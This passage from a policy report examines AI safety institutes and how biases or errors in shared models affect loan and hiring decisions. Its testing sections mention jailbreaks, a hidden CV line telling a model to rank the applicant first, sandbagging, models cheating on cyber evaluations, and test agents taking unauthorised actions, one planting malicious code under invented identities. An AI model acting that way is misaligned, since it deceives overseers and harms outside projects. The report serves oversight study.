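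Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that big would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed, so the improvement was probably real.

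One complete attack is enough to show that a model can carry one out, so the exact success rate doesn't matter much for this purpose. But a laboratory would need thousands of runs to show that a model tends to favour some applicants, because one rejected CV is very little evidence of bias.

The simulated network in AISI's test had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The scores also need checking because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

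The institutes often test a different version of a model from the one customers get. To measure the most that American models could do, CAISSI switched off the developers' external filters but left in place the refusals trained into the models. It then tested the safeguards separately, on the public versions. Vendors of the loan and CV products would normally use a public version.

Institutes also need to compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. CAISSI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

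$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's ability and $d$ is the task's difficulty, both in points. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of completing the task. When its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds of success are ten to one, a probability of about 91%. On this scale, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. The scale covers cyber-attacks, software, science and mathematics, so a bank couldn't use it to predict how a model would treat a loan applicant.

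### Biology, safeguards and autonomy

For biological and chemical risks, the institutes test how much a model would help someone who wanted to do harm. One AISI test measures how well models help troubleshoot laboratory experiments. CAISI asks a model sensitive biological questions and records how often it answers and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not how useful its answers would be.

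Safeguard tests measure how easily someone can get a model to do what it should refuse, and their results depend heavily on wording. CAISSI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber-attacks, first unaltered and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The model refused most of them both times. CAISSI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attack code, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none.

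Britain's AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

The safeguard test closest to our CV product is for hijacking. CAISSI gives the model emails, calendar entries and documents to work through, with hidden instructions in them to do something else. A job applicant could try the same trick on Employer B by hiding a line in her CV that tells the model to rank her first. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but when CAISSI used software to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 failed sooner than American closed models.

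Autonomy tests check for abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself or breaking out of the closed environment it runs in. AISI also studies "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Ticong reports that during a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI published an account of the incident, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations.

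### Who sees the results

The developer usually learns of problems first, which is the main practical benefit of testing before release. Anthropic has used AISI's findings to change its defences, according to Ticong. Some results appear in the developer's system card, the document it publishes about a new model. For example, Anthropic included results from AISI's cyber tests in its card for Claude Opus 5.

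The institute may also publish its own summary. AISI's post about Mythos Preview gives the scores, the main limitations and some advice to organisations, such as installing security updates promptly and controlling access. A bank's security staff could use that advice, but the post contains nothing about lending.

### What the institutes leave out

AISI's website gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether models behave as intended), control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Fairness in credit or hiring isn't among them, and no AISI blog post from February 2024 to October 2026 mentions it in the title or summary. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't include a test of it either.

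The closest AISI comes to research on employment is a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks, which concerns people who already have jobs. In finance, AISI has developed a way to measure how much models can help with fraud. This matters to banks and their customers but is unrelated to decisions about who gets a loan.

AISI's 2023 plans covered discrimination and other effects on society, but its first technical results, published in May 2024, were about cyber, chemical and biological risks, agents, and safeguards. Ministers removed bias from its remit nine months later. This sequence gives some support to Peter Kyle's claim that the change of name reflected what the team was already doing.

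AISI has still studied some of AI's effects on society, including how well chatbots persuade people, whether they flatter their users, and whether they misinform voters. These subjects could also be politically awkward, so a wish to stay out of politics can't fully explain why AISI left out discrimination.

### Money, staff and leadership

The two institutes do similar work with very different resources. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, published on 8 November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer includes a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, that the Associated Press leaves out.

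| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Director | Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister | Arvind Raman, acting, who also runs NIST |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, which took it over from DSIT in 2026 (AISI's website still names DSIT) | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |

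AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. AISI has also changed directors since 2025, but its chief strategy officer has been there from the start.

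In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

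AISI has no formal powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, and Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser. Developers also seem to find AISI more useful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI.

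The Associated Press story is mostly about CAISI's independence. Two former officials told its reporter that CAISI's connection to the White House was recent and informal. Critics fear that officials will change or hide findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

AISI is about as close to the head of government and advertises its backing from No. 10 on its website, so closeness alone can't make an institute untrustworthy. Whether outsiders can see the results matters more. AISI has published dozens of posts in 2026, including the embarrassing one about its own test.

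### Whether CAISSI has stopped publishing

Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. But the news section of CAISSI's official page, maintained by NIST, features the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that didn't exist when the reported halt began. The dates explain most of the contradiction:

- **1 May 2026:** CAISSI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.
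- **2 June:** President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced models. It gives the Treasury and two security agencies the job of creating classified tests of their cyber abilities.
- **9 June:** The Wall Street Journal reports that administration officials have told CAISSI to stop publishing assessments while the order takes effect. CAISSI continues to test models internally.
- **8 July:** CAISSI finishes its assessment of GLM-5.2. It can't have published the final text before 17 July, because the document quotes Z.ai's market value on that day.
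- **23 July:** CAISSI and AISI publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They update it on 12 August.
- **8 November:** Associated Press reports that publication has stopped.

The Journal's story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, described a halt without mentioning any exceptions. At least two exceptions came out more than three months before the Associated Press report. CAISI seems to have published no model assessments since then, so the report is right about the autumn but leaves out what happened in July.

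Nobody has publicly explained the exceptions. Both were about Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration had told CAISSI to investigate. AISI could presumably have published the Kimi K3 results without CAISSI. The assessments also included some American models' scores for comparison. For example, on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

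Two members of Congress raised different concerns about what CAISSI publishes. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISSI publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its work. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce secretary on 13 August asking why CAISSI couldn't publish its assessments, although his letter cites the Kimi K3 assessment from three weeks earlier. His main complaint, which was narrower and more accurate, was that CAISSI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either.

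More American test results may now be secret. The June order asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. According to Budd's letter, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The administration has finished a framework for the testing but hasn't published it.

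### When a developer says no

In February 2026, Narayan praised AISI's access to unreleased models, but on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

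*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports on 25 September of a second refusal within the month, under which AISI would not get to test new models from either company. After the first refusal, the Cabinet Office had said that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

After a refusal, AISI could still test Fable 5.1 as any customer can, because it is generally available. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks more kinds of work. By the time AISI tested it, however, the loan and CV vendors could already have built Fable 5.1 into their products, and the developer would have to fix any fault while people were using those products.

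Ministers have no good answer to this under the present arrangement. Anthropic trusted AISI with a great deal in 2025, even though the institute had no powers, but that trust did not give AISI any means of insisting a year later.

Some developers want the American institute, CAISI, to be stronger, and OpenAI has called for it to have more money and responsibilities. That may be because CAISI's tests are useful. But companies also worry that security officials would slow down their releases, and they may prefer to be tested by CAISI because it has no power to delay them.

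### From an institute to a regulator

If AISI found that the frontier model in the running example marks people down for career gaps, it would tell the developer. It could also tell the FCA, through the kind of relationship that Mills recommended.

The FCA would then have to find out which lenders use the model. Some banks may not know which model or version their vendor uses, but the FCA could make them find out and have an answer within weeks.

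In hiring, a test finding would probably not be traced to the employers that use the CV product, because no public body has a list of them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission or the data protection regulator would have to identify the vendor and then persuade or compel it to name its customers. The financial, data protection, competition and communications regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but neither the equality commission nor AISI is a member.

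How test results reach regulators is less clear in the United States. CAISI's official task list includes coordinating evaluations with other federal bodies, such as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The list isn't exhaustive, but it mentions no agency that deals with banks, consumers or employers.

That makes it hard to accept Representative Obernolte's claim that CAISI's evaluations give sector regulators a toolbox, at least for the decisions discussed here. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers hijacking and security, so a bank supervisor could use it if a bank wanted to run that model, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission couldn't. At the hearing where Obernolte made the remark, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, emphasized technical standards more than evaluations, according to MeriTalk.

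Standards may be the more realistic way for the institutes' work to reach regulators, though a slow one. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises banks to take part in CAISSI's work on AI agents because NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what supervisors expect. If a future standard included tests of agents for unfair treatment, examiners could start asking banks whether they had followed it. CAISSI's published plans for agents cover security, identity and making systems work together.

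CAISSI also arranged online listening sessions for April 2026 to hear from people in financial services, health care and education about barriers to adopting AI, including regulatory ones. Hiring wasn't one of the subjects. In these sessions, companies give information to the institute, but that information isn't much use to a regulator looking for faults. CAISSI doesn't seem to have published any results.

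Australia's AI Safety Institute has made the most explicit promise, saying it "will provide technical information and insights" to regulators. It describes workers' rights and anti-discrimination law as part of the existing framework for Australia's approach, so the plan covers both lending and hiring. The joint tests Australia has contributed to so far covered other topics, such as how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak data.

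Australia's AI safety institute was still recruiting in March 2026. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) doubt that the regulators can do their share of the work. They argue that dealing with discrimination and privacy will take money and more coordination than Australian agencies have shown before, and that courts have decided almost no test cases on AI under discrimination law. Better technical advice would help with the lack of test cases only if somebody brought a case.

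### Bank supervisors and Mythos

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of an institute's work reaching financial authorities. Within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, the Bank of England and the Treasury arranged to meet the following week to discuss the threat to the financial sector, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Narayan said AISI considered the model the most capable it had ever evaluated for cyber-attacks.

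It is harder to say how much AISI's findings had to do with the meeting. Anthropic's warning about Mythos might have been enough to alarm a central bank. AISI could add an independent check. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, points out that AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. AISI's finding about weakly defended networks also gave banks a better idea of what to worry about than Anthropic's general claim did.

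On 16 April Anthropic said it expected to extend access to Mythos to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Banks could then look for flaws in their own systems before an attacker did, without waiting to hear from a regulator or an institute.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July four publicly released closed models had taken over a simulated network that only Mythos Preview could take over in April. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and its developer planned to let anyone download the model before the end of that month. By August, a supervisor still relying on the April result would have had badly outdated information.

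The meeting was also a fairly weak form of regulatory action. The Bank of England supervises banks' defences against cyber-attacks and could have ordered improvements, but there is no public sign that it did so because of AISI's tests. The US Commerce Department imposed much tougher restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using export controls for reasons of national security.

Both cases were about cyber risk. There is no documented case of a regulator acting on a safety institute's finding about a credit or hiring decision, and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published such a finding.

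## How faults in a shared model reach loan and job decisions

Suppose the frontier model in the running example tends to mark people down for time out of work. Neither vendor asked for this, and both may be unaware of it. The woman who spent two years raising a child loses points when she applies for the car loan and again when she applies to Employer B. She could also lose points anywhere else a vendor has built on the same model.

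The FCA could find the pattern at the bank, but nobody is likely to look for it at Employer B, and AISI doesn't test for it. She could therefore lose out at both the bank and Employer B even if all these bodies did their jobs properly.

This matters only if real models have such tendencies and the tendencies persist in the products vendors build on those models. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly by varying an applicant's name, race or university. None of the experiments described here varied career gaps.

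### Experiments on hiring

The usual method is older than AI. Researchers send employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a race or sex, and count the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent the pairs to 14 language models instead. They took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs, invented four pairs of candidates for each, and told the models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for sex. Some of the results, in percentage points:

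| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male candidates. Its race gap was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among 108 large American companies. The later models either had no clear race gap or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A preference in either direction is a legal problem because discrimination law protects white and male applicants too.

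Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the averages.

This study gave the models a short profile and asked for a one-word answer, which is cruder than a real CV product. More realistic tests can give larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real CVs and told the models, in four wordings, not to discriminate. In a simple test, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. They then added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Across all the models and settings, gaps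 in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

It was hard to predict when a gap would appear. It vanished when the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, then came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates (Employer B interviews the top 16%). The phrases about diversity from Meta's careers page didn't seem to explain the gap, which was about as large without them. The models' written reasoning didn't help explain it either. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

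Removing candidates' names wouldn't solve the problem, because some models favoured candidates who listed an alumni group at a historically Black university over those who listed one at a mostly white university.

Karvonen and Marks also tried a fix inside the model, which represents its input at each layer as a long list of numbers, $v$. They compared these numbers for text about different groups and found a direction, $u_d$, that separated the groups' averages. They then moved every input to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

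$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\left(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\right)u_d$$

Here $d$ stands for race or sex, $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ is the input's position along the direction, and $b_d$ is the midpoint. If text about white people averaged 3 on the race direction and text about Black people averaged 1, every applicant's position would be set to 2. This change cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, on four open-weight models. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

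A vendor that rents a closed model can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals. Only the developer could, and no lending or employment regulator supervises the developer.

Other studies broadly agree that models score women higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study set in Japan, describes this pattern as widespread, but cites one contrary finding, in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of adverts in male-dominated fields. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), which covers 12 models and 40 job descriptions, found that recent models had less bias by race and sex, but that bias by educational background persisted. An employer can lawfully prefer some universities to others, unless that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

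### Experiments on lending

In an early lending study, by contrast, Bowen, Stein and colleagues added a race to real loan applications and found that models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, especially on riskier loans (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, 2024). Telling the models to be unbiased closed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same pattern in several generations of models.

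Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, simulated 197 mortgage applications with realistic incomes, debts and credit scores. They asked five open-weight models from mid-2024 to set an interest rate, and changed only whether the application described the person as Black or white. All five quoted Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On the average loan of $285,000, that adds about $140 to $910 in interest in the first year. Studies they cite found a gap of 7 or 8 basis points in human lending after allowing for risk.

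The models behaved more erratically when they had less information. Given only a credit score and a race, one model quoted Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower than white applicants. In a similar test, another charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when its instructions described it as a white loan officer and 37 basis points less when they described it as a Black one. Adjusting the models' internals reduced the gaps by a third on average.

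Cook and Kazinnik meant this as a worst case. Lenders don't normally leave the decision to an off-the-shelf model, let alone give it the applicant's race.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved both groups at nearly the same rate, 27.27% for typically white names and 27.13% for typically Black names, and gave different answers in only 22 pairs.

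The researchers then looked inside the model and found that the names produced an internal difference that grew through most of the layers and almost disappeared in the last one. When they strengthened this difference in the middle layers, almost all of the 32 approvals they tested for white names turned into refusals. The model had kept the information about race but learned not to use it in its decisions.

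Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's answers isn't enough. Their concern is reasonable if a vendor retrains the model on its own lending data, because retraining might undo what the developer taught it. The concern is weaker if the vendor uses the model unchanged, since the bank acts on the model's answer, not its internal numbers.

General mistakes may affect more borrowers than racial gaps do. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on processing mortgage applications. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Non-English names also skewed the models' judgements about who was foreign.

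### One model, three results

Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of these studies, with a different result in each:

| Study | Task | How the model learned of race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Offer a phone interview? | Name | Favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points |
| Cook and Kazinnik | What interest rate? | Stated outright | Charged Black applicants 5 basis points more |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Approve a mortgage? | Name | No significant gap |

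The tasks and wording differ too much for a direct comparison, but a shared model doesn't have to cause the same fault in every product. This supports regulation at the point of use. If AISI had tested this model only on CVs, it might have told the FCA to look for a bias in favour of Black borrowers.

A model's tendency seems to be more consistent within a single task than across tasks. When Karvonen and Marks replaced Meta's details with those of General Motors or Palantir, the gaps were still in the same direction. Two CV-screening vendors using the same model could therefore easily pass on the same preference.

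Tendencies also change when developers release new models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which came after GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. If a vendor had switched from one to the other halfway through a year, the employer's annual figures would show a gap of about 0.75 points in favour of white names, which would not match the gap in either half. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026, and many of the 14 were small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the models vendors use now.

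### When everyone uses the same screener

Even a model with no bias against any group makes mistakes. When many organisations make decisions with the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the same people may get the wrong result everywhere.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%.

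Real systems fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They put the value of the ten judges at about 3.5 independent ones, which matches a standard formula for $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5$$

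Models' errors may overlap much more when they rate CVs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because an odd human rating would count as an error by every model.

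To apply these correlations to the ten employers, assume that each qualified person has her own chance of a wrongful rejection, high for some and low for others, with an average of 20%. (The table uses a standard version of this assumption, the beta-binomial model.)

| Correlation between the employers' errors | Chance that all ten wrongly reject the same qualified person |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10 million |
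| 0.21 | About 1 in 450 |
| 0.65 | About 1 in 14 |
| 1 (identical) | 1 in 5 |

The 0.65 figure is probably too pessimistic, because yes-or-no decisions usually correlate less than the ratings behind them. But even the weaker correlation makes rejection by all ten about 20,000 times as likely as if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 models, about 20% got none. With a single shared model it would be 75%, because every firm would interview the same people. Using different models therefore excludes far fewer applicants than sharing one, but the models' selections still overlap heavily. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, so it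 could grow as models improve. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics data, which Bommasani and colleagues used to follow the same people across employers. The pymetrics product recommended rejecting 10% of those who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average of 41.8% of applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

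Most of these employers had their own pymetrics model. But every model used an applicant's results from mostly the same games, and pymetrics kept those results for 330 days. For comparison, the researchers examined the earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. In that experiment, the number of candidates rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

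No one in the pymetrics data seems to have been unemployable. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But in a simulation of more realistic job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to get the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. These results are for game-based assessments, not language models, and the researchers had no measure of who would have done the jobs well.

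*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives a good reply to the worry about monoculture in hiring. Once a firm fills a vacancy, the other firms must hire someone else. If ten firms share a ranking and each has one vacancy, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. Ten people get jobs whether or not the firms share a model, though not necessarily the same ten. Kim and colleagues found that applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. However, firms with a common algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms with separate, individually less accurate methods, according to a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan summarised in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

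The reply is weaker for loans. A bank usually lends to anyone who clears its cut-off, whereas an employer works down a list until it has filled its vacancies. If every bank's model wrongly scores a borrower at 40, she is unlikely to get a loan later just because stronger applicants have gone elsewhere.

It also doesn't help much if the excluded people are disproportionately women or members of a racial minority, as the paper acknowledges. But if the model keeps rejecting people for a quirk of their CVs unrelated to any protected trait, discrimination law may offer them no protection.

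### What each organisation can see

The information that someone would need to trace a fault is scattered:

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and the model's internals | Who gets the loan or the job |
| Vendor | Its own instructions and the scores for all its clients | The training data and internals of a closed model |
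| Bank or employer | Its own applicants and decisions | The vendor's instructions and other firms' results |
| FCA | Any authorised bank's records, if it asks | The developer's data and the model's internals |
| AISI | The model, sometimes before release | The finished products and their results |

Even AISI has had limited access to models. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in its 2024 critique that evaluators could usually send prompts to a model but not examine its training data.

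A bank can avoid part of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The model then changes only when the bank changes it, and the bank's staff can inspect or correct its internals, as Cook and Kazinnik did. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer this approach, partly because it keeps customers' data in-house. Few employers have the staff to run and inspect a model themselves.

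Researchers with full access to a model may still be unable to explain it. Tripathy and Buckmann had access to all of Gemma's internals but couldn't trace its representation of race to particular features.

Contracts can help a firm that rents a closed model. The FCA suggests negotiating for notice of model changes. A bank could also ask its vendor to keep using a fixed version for several months, to allow test applications, and to record which version scored each applicant. But the vendor can promise a fixed version only if the developer keeps that version available. A large bank might get terms like these, whereas an employer with 200 applicants will probably have to accept the standard contract.

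A regulator can test a closed product by sending it made-up applications. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that the made-up applicants need to resemble the people the model serves, or the audit may overstate or understate the disparity. Several auditors can pool their statistics, so in principle the FCA and the equality commission could test the same model together. If banks also contributed results, the regulators would have to guard against invented numbers from a participant working with the model's provider.

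The Critical Third Parties regime, which has no equivalent in hiring, also applies to the largest suppliers. But it covers threats to the financial system, and a model that treats career gaps unfairly is unlikely to count as one.

### Testing results instead of models

Defenders of the current division can argue that none of this access is necessary. If a bank refuses too many women, the disparity will appear in its own figures, whether the fault began in the training data, the vendor's instructions or the bank's cut-off. The bank must then justify the disparity or fix it. On this view, a regulator only has to make sure firms check their results.

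Employers can test a hiring model for racial gaps using matched pairs of applications that differ only in the name, without waiting for real applicants. An employer that passes half its applicants would need about 1,000 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's. If it compared real applicants instead, it would need nearly 9,000 of each race. A small employer can therefore run a useful test if the vendor allows it, and the vendor could run the test once for all its clients.

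But a name test finds only one kind of fault. To judge a penalty for career gaps, the employer would also need to know whether gaps predict job performance. A bank has a similar problem, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A model can also treat groups almost equally while making individual decisions that are close to arbitrary. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied complaints about financial companies, not loan applications. He had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class, with instructions to keep the facts. Three AI systems then decided what the customer should get. On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the gaps between groups in how often they were awarded money were all within half a percentage point. But two versions of the same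 complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. An applicant refused a loan because of her wording would have good reason to object, even if no group had been disadvantaged.

*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) found that signs of a prestigious education shifted applicants' scores in simulated credit decisions but barely changed approvals. A bank that checked only its approvals would miss this shift, which would matter if it also used the scores to set interest rates.

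Monoculture is the hardest case for the defenders. In the example of the ten employers, each one wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants whether or not they share a model, so a single employer's testing could not reveal that all ten were rejecting the same people. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from vendors, who can track an applicant across employers.

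Faults are also harder to fix than to find. The employer can reword its instructions, remove some information or change vendors, but it has to test again after each change. Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this removed 94% of the education gap and 87% of the social class gap. For another system, it reversed two of the gaps and didn't make individual decisions more stable.

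Someone also has to require firms to test their models. In the US, Turner Lee told Congress in *Recommendations for responsible use of AI in financial services* (2025) that the government had revoked 2023 guidance directing regulated firms to evaluate their underwriting models for bias. In Britain, the FCA can require such testing from banks under the Consumer Duty, but no one routinely requires it from employers.

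### Gaps in British protection

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) described AI as spreading through every sector while the law governing it was diffuse. It set three tests for British policy (coverage, capability and urgency) and made 18 recommendations.

Regulatory coverage of hiring has barely improved, and hiring still has no regulator. The institute had also been watching a data-protection bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election. Parliament replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which doesn't clearly entitle the rejected applicant to learn which model a product uses, so she couldn't tell whether the bank and Employer B had turned her down for the same reason.

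Capability has grown unevenly between AISI and the existing regulators. In 2023 the government set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, ten times what the existing regulators received between them in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that year that an established safety regime typically costs more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry might have to fund it through a levy. Mills has proposed some testing capacity for the FCA, but nobody seems to have proposed any for the equality commission.

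The institute saw legislation as the urgent part. By 2024 it wanted a legal power to compel access to training data as well as models, which Parliament has not granted. It also wanted AISI to help sector regulators develop tests for products in particular settings.

The right to test a version of the model that stays unchanged would be more useful to the FCA than access to the training data, because it is very hard to predict from billions of documents how a model will treat a two-year career gap. The FCA could then submit the same application with and without the gap, see whether the fault lay in the model or in the vendor's instructions, and warn every other bank whose product uses that version.

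## Other ways to divide the work

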